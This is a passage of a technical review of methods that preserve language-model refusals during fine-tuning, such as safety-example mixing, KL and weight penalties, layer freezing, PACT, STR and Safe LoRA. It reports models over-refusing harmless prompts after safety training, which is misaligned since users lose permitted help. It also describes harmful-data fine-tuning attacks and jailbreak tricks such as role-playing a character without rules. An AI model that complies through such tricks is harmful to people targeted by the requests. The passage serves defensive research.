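| DeepAlign | 0.046 | 0.264 | 0.108 | 0.250 | 0.029 | 0.073 |

With harmful data, every method worked fairly well after five epochs of fine-tuning but much less well after 20. Plain mixing prevented about three quarters of the rise in attack success rate after five epochs, but only about a third after 20.

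The ASR rose less after fine-tuning on code and mathematics, but the safety examples also prevented a smaller share of that rise. After 20 epochs of mathematics, the ASR was 0.135 with plain mixing and 0.145 with no protection, a difference of about three answers on a test of 330 prompts.

The other two models followed the same pattern. When Mistral was fine-tuned on mathematics with DeepAlign, its ASR fell from 0.236 to 0.170 after five epochs, then rose to 0.224 after ten and 0.283 after 20. The safety examples made the model safer at first, but further training more than reversed the gain. These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival method, so the exact ranking of the four methods deserves some caution. But the ASR rose between five and 20 epochs for every method, on every dataset and in all three models.

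Zhang and colleagues found that task performance generally kept improving with further training, so developers often have a good reason to continue. A higher learning rate is tempting for a similar reason. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues raised it tenfold in plain fine-tuning, accuracy improved on most tasks, but safety deteriorated much more than at the lower rate in all three models they tested.

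According to Zhang and colleagues, protection fades because the combined gradient still contains the part of the task gradient that weakens refusals, so the damage accumulates. Their method, SPF, removes this conflicting part instead of trying to outweigh it.

Another possible explanation is that the model may nearly memorise the safety answers, because a fixed safety set repeats the same prompts and answers in every epoch. The loss on these examples would then be close to zero and their gradient tiny, even while the model was becoming less likely to refuse other harmful requests. Both explanations fit the rising ASR. Measuring the loss on the training safety examples and on a held-out set of safety examples would help to tell them apart, since memorisation would keep the training loss low while the held-out loss rose.

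### A good average can hide serious failures

Mixing methods usually minimise the average loss over the safety examples, which may barely rise even when the model fails on a few of them. For example, if fine-tuning raises the loss by 2.0 on five of 100 examples and leaves the other 95 unchanged, the average rises by only 0.1.

A rise of 2.0 divides the probability of the safe answer by about 7.4, so a refusal that had a probability of 0.9 now has a probability of 0.12. If the loss on all 100 examples had instead risen by 0.1, the average would be the same, but the same refusal would still have a probability of about 0.81. A developer who saw only the average could not distinguish these two cases.

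Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Beyond Average Safety*. For any limit $\mu$ on the average rise and any higher failure threshold $\tau$, a share $\delta$ of the examples can exceed the threshold without breaking the limit, provided that $\delta\tau < \mu$. The proof puts that share just above the threshold and leaves every other example unchanged.

A limit on the average still gives some protection. If no example has improved, an average rise in loss of 0.1 means at most 10 per cent of the examples can have worsened by more than 1.0. But improvements can cancel out failures. If the loss on the 95 unaffected examples had fallen by 0.1 each, the average rise would be only 0.005, despite the same five failures.

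### Limiting the share of failures

Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the number of failures directly. Let $\Delta_i$ be the rise in loss on safety example $i$ compared with the model before fine-tuning. Their rule is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \;\le\; \delta$$

where $n$ is the number of safety examples and the term in the sum is 1 if $\Delta_i$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The rule therefore allows at most a share $\delta$ of the examples to fail. This is a *chance constraint*, a kind of limit that comes from research on making decisions under uncertainty.

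Gradient-based training cannot use this count directly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves it exactly the same, so it has no useful slope. In their experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab replace each 0 or 1 with a ramp:

$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\bigr) - \delta \;\le\; 0$$

The number $\beta$ sets how steep the ramp is. The ramp is never below 0 and is at least 1 for every failed example, so its average is at least the true share of failures. Keeping $C$ at or below zero therefore guarantees that the original rule holds on the safety set.

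At each training step, the method looks for the smallest change to the ordinary task step that keeps the model within the limit. A formula gives the answer directly. If $g_u$ is the task gradient and $\nabla C$ is the gradient of the limit, the model moves in the direction

$$d = -g_u - \lambda \nabla C, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{-\nabla C \cdot g_u + \kappa C}{\lVert \nabla C \rVert^2}\right)$$

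When the ordinary step is already acceptable, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is unchanged. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly the model may use up any remaining room below the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate, so one step can use up all of that room but, to a first approximation, no more.

For example, suppose the model is exactly at the limit, the task gradient is (3, 1) and the gradient of the limit is (−1, 2). Then $\lambda$ is 1/5, and the update direction changes from (−3, −1) to (−2.8, −1.4). A step of size 0.1 lowers the task loss by 0.98 instead of 1.00 and leaves $C$ unchanged. In effect, $\lambda$ is a safety weight that the method recalculates at every step, so nobody has to guess $\alpha$ for each task. Developers still have to choose $\tau$, $\beta$ and $\delta$, although the results varied only modestly when Entesari and Fazlyab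 tried different values on one task.

The ramp approximates the count less closely than it may appear to. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With these values, $1 + 10(\Delta_i - 0.1)$ simplifies to $10\Delta_i$. The limit then requires the average rise in loss to stay at or below 0.005, with improvements counted as zero so that they no longer cancel out failures. This is strict, but it still limits only an average.

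In the two sets of 100 examples, five rises of 2.0 and 100 rises of 0.1 both average 0.1, so both sets break the ramp's limit by the same amount. The original rule would have allowed both, because 5 per cent of the examples fail in the first set and none rises by more than 0.1 in the second. Entesari and Fazlyab also describe an exponential replacement, $\exp(\beta(\Delta_i - \tau))$, which would penalise large failures more heavily. With $\beta = 2$, its average is about 3.0 for the first set and 1.0 for the second.

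To test the method, they first trained Qwen-3.5-4B on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half film reviews and half harmful pairs. The fine-tuned model answered 700 harmful test prompts, and a moderation model estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The table shows percentiles of these estimates. For example, a tenth of the answers scored above the 90th percentile.

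| Percentile | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Chance-constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.094 | 0.119 | 0.089 |
| 50th | 0.296 | 0.446 | 0.272 |
| 90th | 0.738 | 0.890 | 0.726 |
| 95th | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.827 |
| 99th | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.947 |

The method kept the whole distribution close to where it had started, or slightly below, while accuracy on the film reviews was 95.7 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent after plain fine-tuning. This is a good result given the large share of harmful data. But plain fine-tuning raised the 50th percentile by as much as the 90th, so the damage extended beyond a few bad cases. The study's seven rival defences also did not include a version of the same method with an ordinary limit on the average, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from limiting failures and how much from correcting every step under a strict limit.

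The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory, because each step estimates $C$ from only ten safety examples. If 5 per cent of the full set failed, about 60 per cent of random batches of ten would contain no failures. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling errors can lead the model to break the limit, and suggest adding a safety margin. The extra calculations roughly double the time each step takes.

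A more basic limitation, which Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge, is that the safety set is still fixed. The method checks only whether the model still gives a high probability to the stored safe answers. A model could satisfy the limit on all 5,000 examples and still comply with a harmful request unlike any of them. They suggest that future versions could use a reward model to judge the fine-tuned model's own answers.

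The chance-constrained method also preserves any faults the model had before fine-tuning. In the same study, the initial training on BeaverTails raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers judged harmful from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. After fine-tuning with the method on film reviews and harmful pairs, the share was still 77.6 per cent.

### More safety examples can mean more false refusals

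Bianchi and colleagues trained a model with 2,000 safety examples, and it was too cautious on more than half of their harmless test prompts. Models trained with fewer safety examples had less of this problem. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest. Some used words with two meanings or figures of speech, such as "kill time", and others asked about harmless targets, such as weeds in a garden. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model overreacted partly because its training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

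*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests that idea. The researchers trained two models, with three and eight billion weights, only on safety examples. They then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts phrased like attempts to trick the model. The ranges below are percentages and cover different test sets and ways of choosing the harmful training prompts.

| Measure | 8 billion, safety only | 8 billion, mixed | 3 billion, safety only | 3 billion, mixed |
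|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts | 32–36 | 14–17 | 44–55 | 14–19 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts phrased like attacks | 74–84 | 30–51 | 90–94 | 52–72 |
| ASR on harmful prompts phrased like attacks | 2.1–3.1 | 5.1–7.9 | 0.9–1.1 | 3.4–6.8 |

The harmless examples greatly reduced false refusals, even on ordinary prompts without their unusual phrasing. They also raised the ASR, although it stayed below 8 per cent. False refusals remained common, and the smaller model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts phrased like attacks. Neither model was learning a separate task, so these figures do not measure how often a model would refuse harmless requests after training on a large task dataset with a few safety examples mixed in.

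The wording of the safe answers may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each safe answer into a refusal statement and an explanation of the refusal. Training only on the explanations reduced refusals of harmless requests and rarely made the model less safe. This suggests that models learn to give the refusal statement in response to prompts that merely look harmful, and that they learn more about what makes a request harmful from the explanations.

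*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) concludes instead that refusal examples are not the cause of false refusals. The paper compares Bianchi and colleagues' approach with its own, which does not rely on refusal examples. In both cases, false refusals were rare at first and became more common as training continued and the model became safer. This shows only that false refusals can arise without refusal examples; refusal statements could still make the problem worse. Training on the explanations alone tested that possibility more directly.

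Zhang, Zhou and colleagues looked for the same trade-off when fine-tuning aligned models on school mathematics. They varied the share of safety examples and found that models with a lower ASR generally refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A small number of Aegis examples reduced the ASR considerably, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the model may have adapted too closely to the limited range of risks in the examples.

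The quality of the examples mattered more. Across the seven tasks, adding 1 per cent of randomly chosen BeaverTails examples raised Llama 3's average ASR from 20.2 to 59.2 per cent, while the same amount of Aegis data lowered it to 7.5 per cent. Fang and colleagues had found a similar problem with BeaverTails in their work on GR-SAP.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' method, DataRx, therefore chooses examples that correct the model's existing mistakes. It has the model answer each harmful prompt, then uses the model's internal states to measure how much more that answer resembles typical refusals than typical compliant answers. It scores the safe answer stored in the dataset the same way, then subtracts the model's score. A large positive result means that the stored answer would teach the model to refuse something it currently gets wrong. One example, about defacing Mount Rushmore, scored 0.24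 because the stored answer was a refusal and the model's own was not a clear one. Another, about slipping an insect into someone's food, scored −0.27 because the model had refused, while the supposedly safe stored answer offered help.

With the same 1 per cent share, examples chosen this way lowered Llama 3's average ASR to 13.7 per cent using BeaverTails and 4.3 per cent using Aegis. But DataRx selects only refusals of harmful requests, so it does not add the harmless requests resembling harmful ones that reduced false refusals in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*.

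## Can safety be kept by holding the model close to its starting point?

An aligned model already refuses harmful requests, so a developer could try to preserve its refusals by limiting how much fine-tuning changes it. The basic form of this approach needs no safety examples. But the model has to change somewhat to learn the task, so the protection depends on how the developer measures change and how much the method allows.

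### Distance in outputs and distance in weights

A KL penalty limits changes in the model's word probabilities. The developer adds it to the task loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the aligned model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both models process the same text, and the penalty grows as their probabilities for the next word diverge.

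The penalty usually compares the fine-tuned model with the original only on text from the task data. If the task is mathematics, the penalty does not directly measure whether the fine-tuned model still refuses to write malware. It can preserve refusals only indirectly, if keeping the mathematics answers similar also limits changes to the weights that refusals depend on.

A weight-distance penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$ to the task loss, where $\theta_0$ is the aligned model's weights. Computing it requires no inputs. Lisa's proximity term is a version of this penalty whose reference point moves during training.

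The penalty applies equally to all weights, whether or not they affect refusals. If the task and safety gradients stayed constant during training, the penalty would shorten the model's path without changing its direction. Halving the distance would then halve both the damage to safety and the improvement on the task. The penalty is worth using only if safety deteriorates faster than task performance improves as the model moves further from its starting point.

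*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) tested "l2 regularization", which usually means a weight-distance penalty. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions from Dolly and Alpaca. The penalty lowered the attack success rate only from 16.0 to 14.4 per cent with Dolly, and left it at 18.5 per cent with Alpaca. The model's instruction-following score, out of 10, fell from 4.46 to 3.81 with Dolly and from 4.98 to 4.13 with Alpaca. A stronger penalty might have protected refusals better, but would probably have lowered these scores further.

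### Freezing the layers that seem to matter

A developer can also freeze some of the model's weights and train the rest. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, calling it safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT). A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they looked for the layers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

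They first compared the internal states that pairs of prompts produced at each layer. In the early layers, a harmful and a harmless prompt looked about as similar as two harmless ones. A gap opened in the middle layers and then levelled off. Versions of the models without safety training showed no such gap.

To find the exact boundaries, Li and colleagues amplified the weights in a block of layers and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refused. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, amplifying layers 6 to 14 by 15 per cent raised the count from 169 to 297. Adding layer 5 lowered the count to 189, and leaving out layer 6 lowered it to 268, so they chose layers 6 to 14.

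Freezing the chosen layers worked well on harmless data. Across four models, full fine-tuning raised the share of harmful questions that the model was willing to answer by an average of 25.5 percentage points, while SPPFT raised it by 3.5. Task performance was similar. Li and colleagues also added harmful examples to 1,000 harmless ones, with these results (percentage of harmful questions answered):

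| Model | Harmful examples added | Full fine-tuning | Lisa | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 53.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 200 | 93.5 | 80.3 | 68.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 50 | 59.4 | 41.9 | 8.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 100 | 90.7 | 61.3 | 23.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 200 | 98.8 | 87.4 | 78.8 |

SPPFT did better than Lisa throughout, but both models answered most harmful questions once the data contained 200 harmful examples.

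A retest in October 2026 was less favourable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, froze the published layers in the same four models and trained them on 100 harmful examples, without the harmless data that Li and colleagues had included. After training, the models refused 0 to 19 per cent of harmful requests, down from more than 92 per cent. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere preserved refusals about as well.

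Freezing layers can still help when a few harmful examples enter the data by accident. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model refused 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests when 5 per cent of its training data were harmful, but only 8 to 14 per cent of requests when the harmful share was 15 per cent. Refusal rates somewhat understate the benefit, because freezing also increased the share of answers that contained no recognisable refusal but were safe according to a classifier. That share was 30 per cent in the runs with 100 harmful examples and large frozen blocks, up from 7 per cent without freezing.

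### A KL penalty against plain fine-tuning

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared a KL penalty with plain fine-tuning and four other training objectives, using the same data, LoRA settings and learning rate for each. The comparison covered school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity, with training budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

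They then sent the models harmful requests using five common tricks for getting round refusals, such as asking for a Wikipedia article on the forbidden subject. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over the tricks and training budgets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.5 ± 1.6 |
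| Engineering | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.0 ± 1.7 |
| Legal reasoning | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.0 ± 1.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 12.4 ± 1.7 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

The penalty made no clear difference on three tasks, and the model trained on mathematics was less safe with it than without it. Yet Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the penalty substantially limits the growth in vulnerability. They report that all the objectives were about equally safe at small budgets and that plain fine-tuning became less safe more quickly at larger ones. If that pattern had held for all five tricks, the model trained on mathematics should have been safer on average with the penalty than with plain fine-tuning. One of their plots does show the penalty doing better on mathematics, but it covers only the trick in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. The penalty may have helped with that trick and not with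 others.

The penalty may also have been too weak for a fair test, because Vennemeyer and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001. In the earlier example, where the probability of a refusal word fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the KL divergence in this direction was about 0.51. Multiplied by $\lambda$, that gives a penalty of only about 0.0005 at that position, while a training token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the task loss.

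Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the models a personality test for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Models trained with plain fine-tuning increasingly chose answers that matched these traits at budgets of 400,000 tokens or more, while those trained with the KL penalty showed no measurable change. So a penalty computed on task prompts may preserve some behaviour outside the task, though this experiment gives little reason to rely on it for refusals.

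### The dilemma of a uniform penalty

Raising $\lambda$ is the obvious remedy for a weak penalty. In March 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, argued that this replaces one problem with another. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed BackdoorAlign.) They describe two ways in which a uniform KL penalty fails when the task data contain harmful examples:

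- If the penalty is too weak, the model loses confidence in the words it uses to refuse, and becomes less safe.
- If the penalty is too strong, it restricts the probabilities of all words, including those the model needs to change to learn the task.

Wang, Shi and colleagues state this as an observation and do not report runs at different penalty strengths. Their one measured example shows only the first failure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, using 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. With a penalty on the whole vocabulary, accuracy was 89.3 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent after plain fine-tuning. But the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 73 per cent, compared with 95 per cent after plain fine-tuning and 7 per cent before any fine-tuning.

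### PACT: protecting the words that signal refusal

Their own method, PACT, applies the penalty only to a small set of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

1. **Find the safety tokens.** The aligned model answers a set of harmful questions. At each position in its answers, the researchers subtract the probability that the same model without alignment training gives to each token from the probability that the aligned model gives to it. They average these differences and keep the 50 tokens with the largest increases. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "Such" and "assistant", but also a comma.
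2. **Weight them.** A token with a larger average increase gets a larger weight, $V(v)$. All tokens outside the set get zero.
3. **Penalise drift.** During fine-tuning, a KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the safety tokens at each position in the training answers.
4. **Correct the reference.** The researchers adjust the aligned model's probabilities to reduce the influence of harmful training examples.

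For the penalty, PACT first reweights the aligned model's probabilities $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\tilde{p}_{\text{ref}}(v) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,V(v)}{\sum_{v'} p_{\text{ref}}(v')\,V(v')}$$

PACT reweights only the reference probabilities, then penalises the KL divergence from them to the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same tokens. The penalty is therefore above zero even for a model that has not changed. For example, if two safety tokens each have probability 0.5 and their weights are 3 and 1, the reweighted reference gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is about 0.13. The penalty would push the model towards the first token, so PACT can strengthen the signs of refusal as well as preserve them.

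The correction in step 4 addresses a problem with any KL penalty computed on harmful training examples. The aligned model, which serves as the reference, predicts each word of a harmful answer from the words before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that an aligned model often continues a harmful answer once someone has started it. The reference model may therefore give a high probability to complying, in which case staying close to it no longer protects refusals.

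PACT therefore also runs the aligned model without the user's prompt and mixes the two sets of predictions. It gives more weight to the predictions made without the prompt when the fine-tuned model spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang, Shi and colleagues take as a sign of harmful context. The correction is strongest at the start of the answer and then fades.

They added these parts one at a time in the news-sorting experiment. The last three columns give the ASR on different sets of harmful requests, and all figures are percentages.

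| Training method | Accuracy | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 89.9 | 83.7 | 52.0 | 95.0 |
| KL penalty on all tokens | 89.3 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 73.0 |
| Only on safety tokens | 88.5 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 69.0 |
| With token weights | 89.2 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 51.5 |
| With corrected reference | 88.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| With fading correction (full PACT) | 89.1 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

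Limiting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the HarmBench rate by only four percentage points, while correcting the reference, which gave the model a better target, lowered it by 41. The table does not show how well a penalty on all tokens would have worked with the corrected reference.

PACT also worked on other models. After training with PACT on mathematics with 10 per cent harmful data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a HarmBench rate of zero, compared with 87 per cent after plain fine-tuning, and its accuracy was about the same. The Qwen model was less safe after training on mathematics, with a HarmBench rate of 29.5 per cent.

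When the news data contained no harmful examples, PACT lowered the HarmBench rate only from 8 to 6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 90.9 to 88.6. Users must also choose its strength, $\lambda$, and Wang, Shi and colleagues found that values above 5 interfered with learning the task. They did not measure false refusals, which matter because PACT can push a model towards words like "cannot".

### Safety token regularisation

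Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, published a simpler method in April 2026. Safety token regularisation (STR) uses words from the stock phrases with which aligned models refuse. The experiments used "I", "cannot" and "can't". The penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\left(\ell^{\text{base}}_{t,k} - \ell_{t,k}\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the length of the training text and $\ell_{t,k}$ is the model's *logit* for safety token $k$ at position $t$. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. STR does not need a version of the model without alignment training, but it does need the aligned model's scores for each training example. In one test, it made each training step about a third slower.

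Bach and Tran fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca using two sizes of LoRA matrix. The model gave harmful answers 23.7 per cent of the time with the smaller size and 31.7 per cent with the larger. When STR preserved the score for "I" alone, these rates fell to 2.9 per cent and zero. They also trained the model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers was 62.3 per cent without STR and zero with it. For a Llama 3 model trained on the same examples, the rate was 47.3 per cent without STR, 13.5 per cent when STR preserved "I" and 4.0 per cent when it preserved both "I" and "cannot".

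These results are strong for such a simple method, especially since STR, unlike PACT, does not correct for harmful training examples. But Bach and Tran used larger values of $\lambda$ for riskier datasets, and a company may not know in advance which datasets are risky.

It is also unclear why STR works. Using randomly chosen tokens made the model safer too, although they have no obvious connection with refusing. Bach and Tran suggest that preserving any of the original model's logits may help it retain other behaviour. A model calculates all its logits from the same internal state, so holding one steady also restricts how that state can change. If this is right, STR may be closer to a general limit on change than its name suggests.

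Bach and Tran acknowledge that token constraints alone "may be insufficient for comprehensive safety alignment". One reason is that a word's probability also depends on the scores of other words. Suppose the only options are "I", with a score of 5, and "Sure", with a score of 2. The probability of "I" is then about 0.95. If training raises the score for "Sure" to 8, the probability of "I" falls to about 0.05, but an STR penalty on "I" is still zero because the score for "I" hasn't changed.

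### Could better training settings be enough?

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the damage from harmless data comes from poor training settings. If they are right, some of the methods above may correct a problem that developers could largely avoid.

The researchers varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each step. With the best settings, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly fell from 16.0 to 4.6 per cent, and its instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89. With Alpaca, the ASR fell from 18.5 to 8.1 per cent, but the score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67. These rates come from searching the answers for refusal phrases, a method that can misclassify them.

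They attribute this to refusals being more fragile than general ability. When they added random noise to the model's weights, refusals disappeared while the instruction-following score fell only slowly. They also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to have a higher ASR. Large or noisy training steps could therefore move a model out of the region where it refuses, even though smaller steps would have taught it the task just as well. In that case, limiting the distance should preserve refusals with little loss in task performance.

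The earlier findings on learning rates and batch sizes also suggest that settings matter. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites a report that seemingly minor changes to the set-up can substantially alter a fine-tuned model's safety results.

But good settings did not work equally well for every model. After training on Dolly with the best settings, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still answered 13.3 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests and a Phi-3 model answered 18.3 per cent. The tuned Llama model also complied with only 74.8 per cent of harmless requests written to resemble attacks, compared with 80.5 per cent after ordinary training, so some of its added safety may have come from refusing more in general.

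Finding good settings takes many trial runs, so Kim and colleagues propose averaging the model's weights over time. This is an *exponential moving average*, or EMA:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current weights, $\bar{\theta}_t$ is the average and $\eta$ controls how much of the previous average remains. The method needs no safety examples. It lowered the Llama model's ASR to 2.7 per cent with Dolly and 3.1 per cent with Alpaca. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the instruction-following score was slightly lower with Dolly, at 4.33, and higher with Alpaca, at 5.38. Averaging protected less well against disguised requests. On a set of these, it lowered the ASR from 57.5 to 37.3 per cent for the Dolly-trained Llama model and from 83.1 to 70.6 per cent for the Qwen model.

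The formula does not fully explain these results. Kim and colleagues give $\eta$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the direct contribution of the original weights shrinks by three quarters at every step and is about one part in a million after ten steps. The average would follow the current weights closely and should behave much like the ordinary fine-tuned model. The training procedure may have pulled the model back towards its original weights more strongly than the formula implies.

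Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, present a theory in which there are fundamental limits on how well a fine-tuned model can combine safety and capability, depending partly on how similar the datasets are and how much their contexts overlap. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because poor settings could make a model much less safe than it has to be, even if no settings could overcome those limits.

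Kim and colleagues also did not train on openly harmful examples. Their hardest dataset used harmless instructions to make the model completely obedient. Training on Zhang and colleagues' 100 harmful pairs removed nearly all of a Llama model's refusals, even with a fairly large batch size. Careful training settings are a sensible precaution for harmless data, but a company that accepts data from strangers will need other safeguards too.

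## Can safety be kept by blocking certain directions of change?

A limit on distance treats all weight changes of the same size alike, although two such changes can affect refusals very differently. If refusals depend on only a few directions of change, a developer could block those and let the weights change freely in all other directions. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many weights, such as lowering one weight by one unit for every two units added to another.

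### Removing the conflicting part of a step

In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the task gradient $g_u$ was (3, 1) and the safety gradient $g_s$ was (−1, 2). Their inner product was −1, so a step down the task gradient raised the safety loss. *Projection* finds the part of one vector that lies along another. Subtracting that part from the task gradient gives

$$g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s = (3, 1) + \tfrac{1}{5}(-1, 2) = (2.8,\ 1.4)$$

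The inner product of (2.8, 1.4) and (−1, 2) is zero, so the corrected gradient no longer conflicts with safety. Entesari and Fazlyab's chance-constrained method takes the same step when the model is exactly at its limit.

The correction slows learning only slightly here, but it slows it more when the conflict is worse. For the task gradient (3, −1), the corrected gradient is (2, 1), and a step of size 0.1 lowers the task loss by 0.5 instead of 1.0. The size of the safety gradient makes no difference, because the correction uses only its direction. This is an advantage over mixing in safety examples, which have little effect while the model is still very likely to refuse.

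After this correction, a model with two weights can change in only one direction. A real model has billions of weights, so blocking a few directions should hardly restrict it, but the difficulty is finding the right directions to block.

### Safe LoRA: comparing a model before and after alignment

Many developers publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model made from it by further training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, used such pairs to estimate a safety direction without any safety examples. For each layer, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's:

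$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

The difference between the base model and the assistant reflects all the training that separates them, including ordinary instruction following, so it is only a rough guide to safety. Using the difference between a chat model and a copy fine-tuned on harmful examples gave very similar results.

Safe LoRA acts after fine-tuning has finished. It compares each layer's LoRA update $\Delta W$ with its projection onto $V$:

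$$\Delta W \;\rightarrow\; V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top \Delta W$$

Safe LoRA replaces a layer's update with its projection when the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold, so the threshold determines how many layers change. Safe LoRA repairs a model after fine-tuning, but later methods have used its alignment difference during training.

Safe LoRA worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on 100 harmful pairs raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 3.0 to 95.8 per cent, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.0. When Hsu and colleagues mixed the harmful pairs with 1,000 conversations to summarise, the ASR was 45.5 per cent without protection and 8.8 per cent with Safe LoRA. Fine-tuning without protection raised the summary quality score from 34 to 50.7, and Safe LoRA reduced it only to 49.8. Safe LoRA had to project about 11 per cent of the layers to achieve this. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct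 it had to project about 35 per cent, and the ASR fell only from 20.6 to 10.3 per cent. Projecting more layers generally reduced task performance more.

When testing on purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the Llama-2 model scored almost the same as before fine-tuning. Its score for general answer quality, for example, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 before. The projection may have just undone the training, which makes these results less informative than they look.

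The mathematics makes it more plausible that some of Safe LoRA's protection comes from shrinking the updates and not from choosing their direction. If $V$ is square and has full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, the formula above simplifies to the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. For their main results, Hsu and colleagues used a faster approximation, $VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$, and this also rescales the update. If $V$ were a single column of length 0.1, the approximation would keep only a tenth of what a true projection keeps.

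### AsFT: a penalty on leaving the alignment direction

Safe LoRA makes an abrupt change to selected layers once the model has learned its task. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that this disrupts what the layers have learned to do together. Their method adds a penalty during training instead, so that the model can adjust gradually:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp \Delta W \rVert^2, \qquad C_\perp = I - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

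$V$ is again the difference between the aligned and base models. The matrix $C_\perp$ extracts the part of the update perpendicular to $V$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on that part, so changes along $V$ are not penalized.

The case for this penalty comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They moved models' weights by different amounts, either along the alignment direction or along the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful examples had moved them, and measured how safe the models remained. The table shows how far the weights could move before the model became unsafe, in the paper's own units.

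| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The models stayed safe under 13 to 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as across it. Yang and colleagues call this long, thin region of safe weights a "narrow safety basin".

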